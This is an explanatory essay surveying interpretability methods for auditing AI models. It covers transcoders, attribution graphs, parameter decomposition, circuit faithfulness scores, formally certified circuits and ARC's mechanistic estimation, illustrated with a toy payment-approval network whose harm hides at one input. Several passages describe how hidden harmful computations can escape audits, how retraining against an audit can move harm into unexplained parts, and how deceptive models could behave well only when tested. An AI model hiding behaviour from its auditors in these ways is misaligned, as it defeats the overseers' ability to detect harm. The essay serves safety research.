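Each d is a feature, a fixed direction that ideally stands for one concept, such as Texas. Each a measures how active that feature is on the current input, and nearly all of them are 0. The last term, e, is the reconstruction error, everything the features miss. A transcoder works similarly but predicts the output of a layer's hidden units from their input, so researchers can substitute it for those units. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads activations at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

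The usual measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the variance of the target. Suppose an auditor of the harmful approval network has only the short account, which leaves p, q and r as the remainder. Its prediction, 1 − u + v, is off by 1 at input 777 and exact everywhere else, so the average squared error over the 1,000 inputs is 0.001. Since y is 1 on 102 of those inputs, its variance is 0.102 × 0.898, or about 0.092. The account therefore leaves about 1.1% of the variance unexplained, all of it from input 777, the only input where the network does harm.

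### How much circuit tracing explains

In *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic study, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder with ten million features on an 18-layer language model and substituted it for the model's hidden units. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they tested only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

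To study a single prompt, the researchers add the errors back in, so that the output exactly matches the original model's. They then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs, and whose edges record how much one node adds to another. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nobody knows what produced them. In the approval network, the graph for 777 would contain an error node that supplies the whole output. An auditor who drew it would know that something was missing, but the graph for any other amount would look complete.

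In one example, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. They point out that a transcoder is likely to do badly on prompts like this one, which are unlike typical text. But unusual prompts matter a lot to an auditor worried about hidden behavior.

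The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. When the model correctly chose option (B), 1945, as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature at that option but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warned that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

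Researchers have since trained cross-layer transcoders on several open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, let the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model share one budget of 360 active features per token. Both papers give attribution graphs a replacement score and a completeness score. The replacement score is roughly the share of influence that flows from the prompt to the output through features instead of errors. The completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit when features supply most of the input to the important nodes.

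| Source | Model | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 11.5% | 0.61 (one graph) | 0.80 (one graph) |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% | | |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

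The methods in the table often leave a fifth or more of the variance unexplained, but the table doesn't rank them, because the models, prompts and numbers of features differ. The middle layers are the hardest to explain. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the error exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19, and letting the layers share one total instead lowered it there by less than two percentage points. Match rates depend heavily on the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model picked the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, but on a narrow set of prompts about agents' memory.

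The unexplained part of a model may be larger than the reconstruction error, so an auditor can't assume that everything outside the error term is explained. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested transcoders against a simpler replacement that keeps only a layer's most active hidden units and applies a learned linear correction. The transcoders reconstructed the layer's output better, but the simpler replacement came closer to the model's predictions. Some transcoder features closely matched a single hidden unit, and these tended to reappear when training started from a different random seed. The other features varied more between runs and didn't match the way the layer responds to small changes in its input.

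### Parts that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method, which requires the parts to sum to the network's original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach cheaper and recovered the known mechanisms of several small artificial networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out its table of token embeddings. The method works roughly like this:

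1. Write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction out. A leftover piece makes the sum exact, and training pushes it towards 0.
2. Train a second network to predict, for each input, how important each piece is, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each piece by some number between its importance and 1, and check that the model's output barely changes. A piece with importance 0 can take any multiplier from 0 to 1, while a piece with importance 1 has to stay as it is.
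4. Penalize importance, so that as few pieces as possible count as important on any input.

It is easy to build a decomposition that adds up to the weights but explains nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that is just a lookup table. It has one part for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text, and a final part that makes the total equal the weights. Step 3 excludes this decomposition because partly switching on the parts for other texts would spoil the output.

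The approval network splits naturally into two parts, which together contain all 16 numbers. One contains the constant 1 and the units u and v, and the other contains p, q and r with their multipliers. Scaling the multipliers of p, q and r by a common factor m changes y only at 777, where this part contributes m, so the part is important on only one of the 1,000 inputs. The network that predicts importance learns from sample inputs. If 777 isn't among them, the penalty pushes the prediction to 0 everywhere, and an auditor would conclude that the model never uses the part. The account includes every weight, but its description of which parts matter, and when, still depends on the data.

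In the language model, about 10,000 pieces were used, and on average 205 of them were important at each token. With all the pieces but without the leftover, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original had a loss of 2.72 about 82% of the way through training, so the gap is equivalent to roughly the last 18% of training. With only the important pieces switched on, the model did as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training.

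Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the multipliers in step 3 that would do the most damage, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give at most about 10.8. Pieces labeled unimportant can therefore ruin the predictions when partly switched off in the wrong combination.

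Nothing switches those pieces off in the real model, so this doesn't show that they do harm. The researchers also argue that requiring complete robustness is too strict, since a search can exploit faint noise from unused pieces. They suggest requiring robustness only to changes people are likely to make. That seems sensible for understanding or editing a model, but less so for an auditor whose verdict drives retraining, because selection pressure can favor the rare exceptions.

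### Why 80% coverage isn't 80% safety

"No part of this network approves payments above 100 dollars" is a claim about all the parts. An auditor who explains four of the five units hasn't established it, because the fifth unit could be ReLU(n − 998), which makes the network approve a payment of 999 dollars when it is added to y.

Selection makes this worse. Suppose the auditor can explain u and v, whatever their weights, but not p, q and r. Training first produces a network whose limit is one dollar too high:

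y = 1 − ReLU(n − 101) + ReLU(n − 102).

The multipliers on p, q and r are 0. The auditor sees the wrong limit and fails the network. The developer retrains against the audit, but the training data still contain wrongly labeled examples that reward approving 101. One possible result is

y = 1 − ReLU(n − 100) + ReLU(n − 101) + [ReLU(n − 100) − 2·ReLU(n − 101) + ReLU(n − 102)].

The part outside the brackets is exactly the benign network, and it is all the auditor can explain. The part in brackets, made from p, q and r, adds 1 at n = 101. Collecting terms gives back the earlier formula, so the outputs are unchanged and the network still approves 101. But the computation that approves 101 is now in the unexplained remainder, so the verdict changes from bad to clean.

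*Circuit-Diff (2026)* reports a milder version of this in real language models. The researchers edited a single fact in a model, then examined the edited model with the transcoder trained on the original. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the more lenient completeness score fell by only about 0.06. The researchers think the error nodes absorbed what the old transcoder could no longer represent. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model didn't restore the score. The experiment didn't select for a clean verdict, so it shows only that a new computation can end up in the remainder, not that training would tend to put it there.

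Even without retraining, coverage doesn't translate directly into safety. Suppose that 90% of candidate models are harmful, that each of these has its harm in one randomly chosen part, and that the auditor can explain 80% of the parts. Of all candidates, 10% are benign and pass, while 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% are harmful and pass. A model that passes is then harmful with probability

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10) ≈ 64%.

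The audit has lowered the risk from 90% to 64%. Explaining 99% of the parts would lower it to about 8%. Retraining against the audit would undermine these figures, because the harm would no longer be in a random part.

### Putting a limit on the remainder

A small remainder does limit the harm if the auditor can prove how much it could change the output. The unexplained units add some quantity R to y. The explained part of the approval network is 1 for amounts up to 100 and 0 above that, so R can't change any decision if its absolute value is always below 1/2.

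The auditor can calculate a limit on R without knowing what p, q and r are for. With multipliers of 1, −2 and 1, the largest values that the units can reach give a limit of 444, as in the earlier proof based on the short account. Shrinking the multipliers shrinks this limit in proportion:

| Multipliers on p, q, r | True effect at 777 | Provable limit on R | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −2, 1 | 1 | 444 | fail |
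| 0.4, −0.8, 0.4 | 0.4 | 177.6 | fail |
| 0.001, −0.002, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.444 | clean |

In the last row, the auditor knows that the network approves every amount up to 100 and nothing else, without having noticed 777. This verdict also holds under selection. Retraining can change what the three units compute, but they can't approve a payment as long as the auditor recalculates the limit from the new weights and it stays below 1/2. However, in the middle row, the auditor fails a network that makes no wrong decisions. To pass that network, the auditor would have to explain the three units by working out how they cancel.

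A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Suppose someone proved that, on any input, the unexplained part of the model changes the probability of any set of next tokens by at most ε. Over T tokens, it could then change the probability of any outcome by at most T·ε. If ε is one in a million, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens could still be up to 10 percentage points more likely to do something terrible than the account implies. The bound also doesn't cover harms that lie in how a model reaches its answers.

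Nobody has a useful limit of this kind for a whole language model, since worst-case errors grow from layer to layer. The search by Bushnaq and colleagues can't supply the upper limit an auditor needs either, because finding a bad case shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

### Choosing what a training step teaches

Goodfire plans to use partial understanding of a model during training by splitting updates into meaningful components, an approach it calls intentional design. The components come from the gradient, the list of small weight changes that would lower the loss at a given step.

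Its example is a text that solves math problems in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at math and starts talking like a pirate. To predict this, researchers multiply each active feature's strength by how far the gradient points in that feature's direction. The resulting list of features includes math and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer could keep the math and drop the pirate speech. Eventually, a language model working from a written set of principles could make such choices for every example.

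Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient, the obvious method, fails because the model learns the same thing another way. It says that other algorithms avoid this problem, and that training hasn't bypassed them in Goodfire's experiments so far.

A commenter quoted earlier replied that the plan works only if the developer can interpret every component, and another compared it to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. The difficulty is the part of the gradient that has no label. Applying it can teach the model unwanted lessons, but discarding it also discards anything useful it contained. In the approval network, a developer could reject the labeled change "raise the limit to 101" and still end up with p, q and r approving 101.

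Goodfire answers that developers can make progress without fully understanding a model's mechanisms, because broad traits such as caution or verbosity are fairly easy to detect and shape. This is plausible for a trait that affects much of what a model does, since such a trait would be hard to fit entirely into the unexplained part of the model. The argument is much weaker for a behavior that appears on one input in a thousand.

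Goodfire also suggests using fast interpretability tools during training and slower, more thorough ones for the final test. It acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent the test can be. The final test could therefore miss the same parts of the model that the training tools missed.

### Nanda's doubts and Gao's reply

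In 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability is unlikely to detect deception reliably in a superintelligent system. Nanda once held the opposing view that developers have to look inside a model because a deceptive one can fake good behavior much more easily than it can fake its internal computation. Nanda agrees that behavioral tests have serious flaws but thinks interpretability's flaws are just as deep. Its tools make errors, and concepts overlap in the same units, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe and expects neither approach to reach it without a breakthrough.

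Nanda therefore recommends combining imperfect methods. Developers could read a model's written reasoning, edit that reasoning to see what changes, question several copies separately and compare their answers, and set traps that tempt the model to misbehave. Interpretability would add evidence whose errors are partly independent of those of the other methods. In the earlier calculation, adding a behavioral test that independently catches 80% of harmful models would lower the risk from 64% to about 26%. This reduction depends on the tests being independent, and retraining a model until it passes both could undermine that independence.

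Nanda's argument is about the tools people are likely to have, so it doesn't count against the claim that a full account could not be Goodharted. Nanda also admits being unable to predict what many human-level AI systems working on interpretability might achieve.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the attempt to understand networks fully. Gao compares testing hypotheses from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the combined results can be misleading, while a proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also expects understanding to outlast tricks that work for unknown reasons, because researchers who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

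Gao cites progress since 2022, when an explanation of one simple language-model behavior used more than two dozen whole attention heads and left out the ordinary hidden units. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, often after a day's work. But one critic in the comments argued that even a rough, unproven case for an answer is hard to make in practice, partly because models can compensate for deleted parts, making important parts look unimportant. Gao's team also got its simpler explanations from new models trained with most of their weights at zero, so these explanations don't yet reduce the unexplained part of the models that developers already use.

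## Accounts tested only on chosen inputs

An account that covers every part of a model can still be wrong on some inputs, but the coverage premise requires it to be right on all of them. In practice, researchers pick a task, work out which parts of the model matter on some examples of it, and test the result on more examples of the same kind. If the model works differently on other inputs, these tests won't show it.

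### Fifty random amounts

Suppose an auditor picks 50 different amounts at random from the 1,000 and studies the harmful approval network on those alone. There is a 95% chance that 777 is not among them. If it isn't, removing p, q and r together leaves all 50 outputs unchanged, because p − 2q + r is 0 at every amount except 777. Replacing the three values with those from another of the 50 amounts has no effect either. The auditor concludes that u and v alone determine the output, which is the short account, and calls the network clean.

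Removing one unit at a time would give a clue. Without q, the network approves every amount from 777 up, which includes about 11 of the 50 amounts. A careful auditor would then ask why the network has three large units that cancel each other out. But many methods search for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the outputs, and these would drop all three units.

Testing more random inputs helps only slowly. If an account passes on 50 of them, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it fails on less than about 6% of all inputs, and this one fails on 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of drawing 777, the auditor would have to test 950 of the 1,000 amounts. Avoiding that much testing would require some way to estimate how likely a rare event is without seeing one.

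### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Trained networks show the same problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention by projecting the vectors that determine which tokens it attends to onto a few dimensions, a common step before interpreting a model. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

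An auditor relying on that simplified model would underestimate the original. Another simplification, which restricted attention to the position with the highest score, would lead an auditor to overestimate it. This simplified model matched the original on every test set except strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified model did slightly better. Overestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety audit, because the real model is worse than the account of it.

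Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models on Java functions. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although more deeply nested Java made no clear difference. Simplification especially affected predictions that copied a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying a single attention head lowered agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This may be because a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data used to make it, and a feature that matters on unusual inputs may vary very little in that data.

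### Scores that depend on the test

Many accounts of language models take the form of circuits. Researchers measure how faithful a circuit is by replacing the activations of everything outside it and checking how much of the model's behavior remains. The best-studied circuit comes from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It names the person who receives something, as in the earlier sentence about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Its score is

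(preference for the right name, circuit only) / (preference for the right name, full model).

The preference is the gap between the raw scores the model gives to the right name and the wrong one. The circuit's discoverers reported that the circuit reproduced 87% of this preference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed small details of the test. They replaced single connections instead of whole parts, took replacement values from one other prompt instead of an average, or made replacements at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Some combinations gave results above 100%, and others gave results below 0%, meaning that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

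Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model's margin for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's margin is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/5, or 80%. Averaging the scores for the two prompts, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. In the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. The scores varied so much between prompts that a circuit could match the model on average and still fail on many individual prompts.

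Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct version of the test, because the test partly defines the task. If researchers replace activations with zeros, the circuit has to compute that a name should come next. If they use averages from similar sentences, that information is already there. Letting the test partly define the task is reasonable when researchers want to understand one mechanism, but a high score is then evidence about a narrower question than an auditor's.

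Newer tools haven't removed this sensitivity. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents twelve circuits with nearly identical scores on one test. Setting everything outside each circuit to zero produced scores ranging from 0.24 to 1.00.

The worse of two accounts can also get the better score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits that automated methods had found for four language-model tasks. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts, then used 100 new prompts to check how often it gave the same answer as the full model or, in one task, an acceptable answer. Depending on the search method, the circuit that did worse on the new prompts had the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

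Geng and colleagues also made pairs by editing known circuits, so a search method could not have caused the errors. The task is to complete a span of years, and any later year is acceptable. The score favored the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros, which is slightly worse than chance. On average, the wrongly favored circuits gave an acceptable year less often than the better ones, by only about one percentage point in the first case and about 26 points in the second.

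Part of the problem is that the test feeds unusual values to the parts inside the circuit, so a circuit can score well by handling those values. Restoring some of the model's normal values in 100 selected cases reversed 96 of the wrong choices. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of many accounts therefore selects partly for accounts that suit the test.

### The worst of a million pairs

An average can look good even if an account fails badly on a few inputs, so researchers have also searched for those failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three known circuits. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement values, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's on all one million combinations.

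| The circuit's task | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Complete a span of years with a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The first circuit did worst on prompts that looked ordinary. In one, Sean gave a basketball to somebody, and the model correctly predicted "Tiffany" while the circuit's top prediction was "them". Many of the others involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that some parts of the model outside the circuit are active mainly when the object is romantic. The prompts used only eight different objects, and the researchers wonder how the circuit would perform on a very different one, such as an atomic bomb.

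Their test was harsher than the original tests, which took replacement values only from closely matched prompts. With matched prompts, the average divergence fell, but the worst cases for the first two circuits were still about 15 and 10 standard deviations above the average. The third circuit did much better, and its top output matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs.

They also calculated how many random samples an auditor needs to bound the divergence. About 1,050 samples give a bound that holds on 99% of inputs, with 95% confidence. A bound that holds on 99.9% of inputs, with 99.9% confidence, requires about 31,000. In the approval network, the amount 777 makes up the remaining 0.1% of inputs.

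### Variants of the same task

A circuit may also fail on ordinary variations of the task it supposedly explains. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four common tasks, changing details such as the grammar or the number of people in a sentence. They found a separate circuit for each variant in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, then tested each circuit on the other variants' prompts.

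Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found with questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. An auditor who had tested only questions about the first object would have had no reason to doubt the circuit.

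Using more varied examples helps, but the result is harder to interpret. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions, the search returned a single circuit that scored at least as well on each task as the separate circuits did. Nearly all of its connections also appeared in at least one of those circuits. They conclude that a high score doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. They propose first grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. This could reveal a rare mechanism if at least a few examples use it, but 777 would have to be in the data to be grouped at all.

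### Testing the developer's understanding

In 2023 Hubinger proposed that evaluators assess the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it understood what sort of model its training had produced, and why. The standard would rise as models became more capable. Hubinger worried that a deceptive model can behave well on any test of its behavior. Catching one means beating a capable adversary, which may not be necessary if the developer prevents deception during training.

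The proposal needs a way to measure understanding, and Hubinger didn't have one. He considered causal scrubbing, auditing games, predictions of the model's behavior, and fixing a behavior by removing training data instead of adding more, but judged each insufficient. Removing data and retraining would also be very expensive if a developer can barely afford to train the model once.

Hubinger also conceded that a test of understanding would be "in the same boat" as behavioral testing if it used an average over a narrow distribution of inputs. If an account is right only on average over familiar inputs, there is no clear reason to trust it about the worst case. Causal scrubbing averages over a distribution of inputs, and Hubinger thought that using everything the model trained on would help but might not be enough. The approval network supports this doubt, since the short account recovered 99%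 of the loss even when averaged over all 1,000 amounts.

Testing an account of a model only on chosen inputs removes much of the proposal's advantage over behavioral tests, at least with today's measures. But an account also has implications for inputs nobody has tried, so an evaluator can ask for a proof that it holds on many inputs at once, or look for an input that should make the model fail if the account is right.

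### Circuits with certificates

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. Their main condition is

|C(x) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every x in a region.

M(x) is the model's output, C(x) is the output when only the circuit runs and the rest of the network has fixed values, and δ is the largest difference the researchers will accept. They offer three guarantees:

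1. The circuit stays within δ of the model on every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given photograph.
2. On chosen inputs, the circuit stays within δ whatever replacement values the other parts receive, as long as some input in a region would produce those values.
3. The circuit contains no unnecessary parts. The weakest version requires only that some part be essential, and the strongest requires that no smaller circuit would do.

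To prove the first guarantee, they join a copy of the circuit to the model so that both receive the same input. A program for verifying neural networks then computes limits on how much their outputs can differ.

In the approval network, the difference between the short account and the network is p − 2q + r. With δ = 0.1, the verifier could certify the short account for all amounts from 0 to 776. It would not certify the account for 0 to 999, because the difference reaches 1 at 777, and it would detect this without anyone first sampling 777. But the certificate for 0 to 776 is valid, and an auditor who chose that range would still miss the harm.

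The third guarantee rules out the explanation that everything matters, but unnecessary parts can be hard to find. In the approval network, the circuit made of u and v is right at 900, but adding p changes the output to 124. Because adding a part can make a good circuit worse, a search that removes one part at a time may stop while unnecessary parts remain. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding a part can't make a good circuit worse if a circuit must satisfy the first two guarantees over suitable regions and if the replacement values can come from different inputs in any combination. The last condition is so strict that the short account would fail even on the region from 778 to 999, because p, q and r cancel only when their values come from the same amount. An auditor would then have to explain these three units even without having tested 777.

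Hadad and colleagues tried the method on small image-recognition networks, with tasks such as reading handwritten digits and traffic signs. Searches based on sampling took less than half a second on average, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of the resulting circuits satisfied the first guarantee, depending on the data set. The certified circuits all satisfied it and were only slightly larger, but finding each one took 3 to 50 minutes on average. Even these certificates cover only small neighborhoods around chosen images, which leaves out most possible inputs. The researchers expect to handle larger models as verifiers improve.

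*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that a circuit won't change if someone adds, removes or swaps a limited number of the examples used to find it, but not that the circuit matches the model. The method runs the circuit search 1,000 times, each time with examples deleted at random, and keeps only the parts that nearly every search selects. It works on larger networks, including GPT-2, although in the main image experiments the guarantee covered a change of only one example.

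Their circuits were more stable than ordinary ones, but they could behave very differently from the model. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the circuits recognized their own classes 94% of the time, compared with 7% for the full network. Anani and colleagues count this as a success, because the circuits had dropped misleading cues, such as the wrist in a picture of a watch. For an auditor it is a serious mismatch, because the circuits make the network look able to recognize photographs that it usually can't.

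### Predicting a failure from the mechanism

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that an account of a model can be right about inputs that nobody used to build the account. The team trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For a set of 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

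In one task, the model must decide whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. According to the account, it marks every open bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This works on typical code, but unlike a true count of the brackets, the average depends on the length of the text. If a nested list has two open brackets among 20 tokens, the average is 0.1. Among 200 tokens it is 0.01, which might be too low.

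The account therefore predicts two mistakes. A stray open bracket in a comment before a simple list should make the model close the list twice, and a very long nested list should make it close only once. The model made both mistakes when the researchers tested it, though ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The researchers derived these inputs from the mechanism, much as an auditor of the approval network can get 777 from the weights.

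The predictions still concerned variations on a single task, and the account covers only a fraction of what the circuit's components do. In another circuit, which closes quotation marks, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 don't matter for closing quotation marks, but the account doesn't rule out that they matter for something else. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples of the task.

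A follow-up, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the computations the model performs. A few successful predictions aren't enough to show that they match, because a different account might have led to the same predictions.

Other researchers have dropped the restriction to chosen tasks. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated method that uses language models to test whether people can understand single weights across all the training data. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be understood in this way, far more than in ordinary models. The wider test matters because one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.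 It improves on testing one task but still leaves out inputs unlike the training data.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable ones. They suggest training a sparse model to mirror a developer's existing model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception. This would take much less computing power, but somebody would have to choose the inputs, and the audit would miss a deceptive computation that ran only on other inputs.

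## Predicting behavior on inputs nobody has tried

Proofs can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but researchers have only obtained useful proofs for small networks or for inputs close to a chosen example. For a large model, an auditor may have to settle for an estimate. ARC wants to calculate from a model's weights how often the model would do something unacceptable, and then train the model to reduce that frequency.

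### ARC's plan

ARC hopes to proceed in four steps:

1. Monitor training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Turn the record into an explanation that an algorithm, called the estimator, can use.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will receive, and have it estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate.

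*Competing with sampling*, a November 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a way to estimate how often a model's outputs would be catastrophic without first observing a catastrophe. A separate program, the detector, labels each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, and an estimator tries to find the average label. According to the post, a model smarter than the detector could fool it. ARC hoped to catch such cases by flagging outputs that look fine for an unusual reason, but it has mostly set that work aside, and it has spent little time on what the detector should reward.

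Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

About three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. Waiting for all three conditions to hold at once would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

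ARC doesn't expect people to read the explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to follow, as long as the estimator can use it. So ARC wants something close to a full account, but one meant for an algorithm rather than a human auditor.

### An average worked out from the weights

For the approval network, the calculation fits in a small table. Over the amounts 0 to 999, a unit that switches on at k has an average activation of

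(999 − k)(1,000 − k) / 2,000.

| Part of the harmful network | Average activation | Multiplier | Contribution to the average of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 404.55 | −1 | −404.55 |
| v | 403.651 | 1 | 403.651 |
| p | 24.976 | 1 | 24.976 |
| q | 24.753 | −2 | −49.506 |
| r | 24.531 | 1 | 24.531 |

The contributions add up to 0.102. Since y is always 0 or 1, this average means the network approves 102 of the 1,000 amounts, one more than it should. The auditor has learned this without running the network, whereas fifty random runs would probably miss the error. The average doesn't show which payment is wrong.

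The developer can also use the estimate in training. If the developer scales the multipliers on p, q and r by a common factor m, the surplus becomes 0.001m, so pushing the surplus towards 0 shrinks the spike. A loss computed from fifty random runs usually wouldn't affect the spike.

But an average of y can hide errors that cancel out. A network that approves 777 and wrongly rejects 50 still has the correct average, 0.101. ARC's detector avoids this because it labels every catastrophe 1 and everything else 0, so good behavior elsewhere can't offset a catastrophe.

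The calculation is exact because the approval network has only one layer of hidden units. In a deeper network, a unit's average depends on how the units before it vary together, so an estimator has to approximate the average.

### Never assuming that the unseen resembles the seen

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule is that a mechanistic estimator never assumes that behavior it hasn't seen resembles behavior it has seen. The rule applies to the parts of a model as well as the whole. If the activations of two units rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume that they will do so on the next one without finding a reason in the weights.

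ARC's example is to estimate what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so ten has two (2 and 5) and twelve has three (2, 2 and 3). If each number gets a score of +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd count, this is the same as estimating the average score.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd count, so the scores add up to 40. A sampling estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers have the same mix. A mechanistic estimate assumes that the two kinds are equally common and that one number's score doesn't help predict another's, so the 1,000 checked numbers change the estimate only by their own tiny share of the total.

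| | Sampling | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40 / 1,000 = 0.04 | 40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004 |
| Share with an even count | 52% | 50.000002% |

The mechanistic estimate is closer to the truth here, but only because its assumptions are good. Mathematicians have proved the assumption that the two kinds are about equally common. When ARC published the example in June 2026, it said that the assumption that the scores are independent was unproven. It noted, however, that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. If either assumption were false, ARC would expect someone to be able to find the reason and give it to the estimator.

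The estimator may still run the model on random inputs. Suppose its initial estimate of a network's average output is 0, and it then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate would be 100 / 2ⁿ. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation for this. Once the estimator has that explanation, it can answer 1.

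This caution is useful against a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. After a hundred good answers, a sampling estimator would rate the model safe, but a mechanistic estimator would draw conclusions about only those hundred inputs. The rule for parts of a model has a similar purpose. No single unit can be deceptive, so an auditor who cleared each unit separately would miss deception that depends on how they interact. ARC therefore wants to break a model into simple pieces that can't combine to produce a bad result.

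### The matching sampling principle

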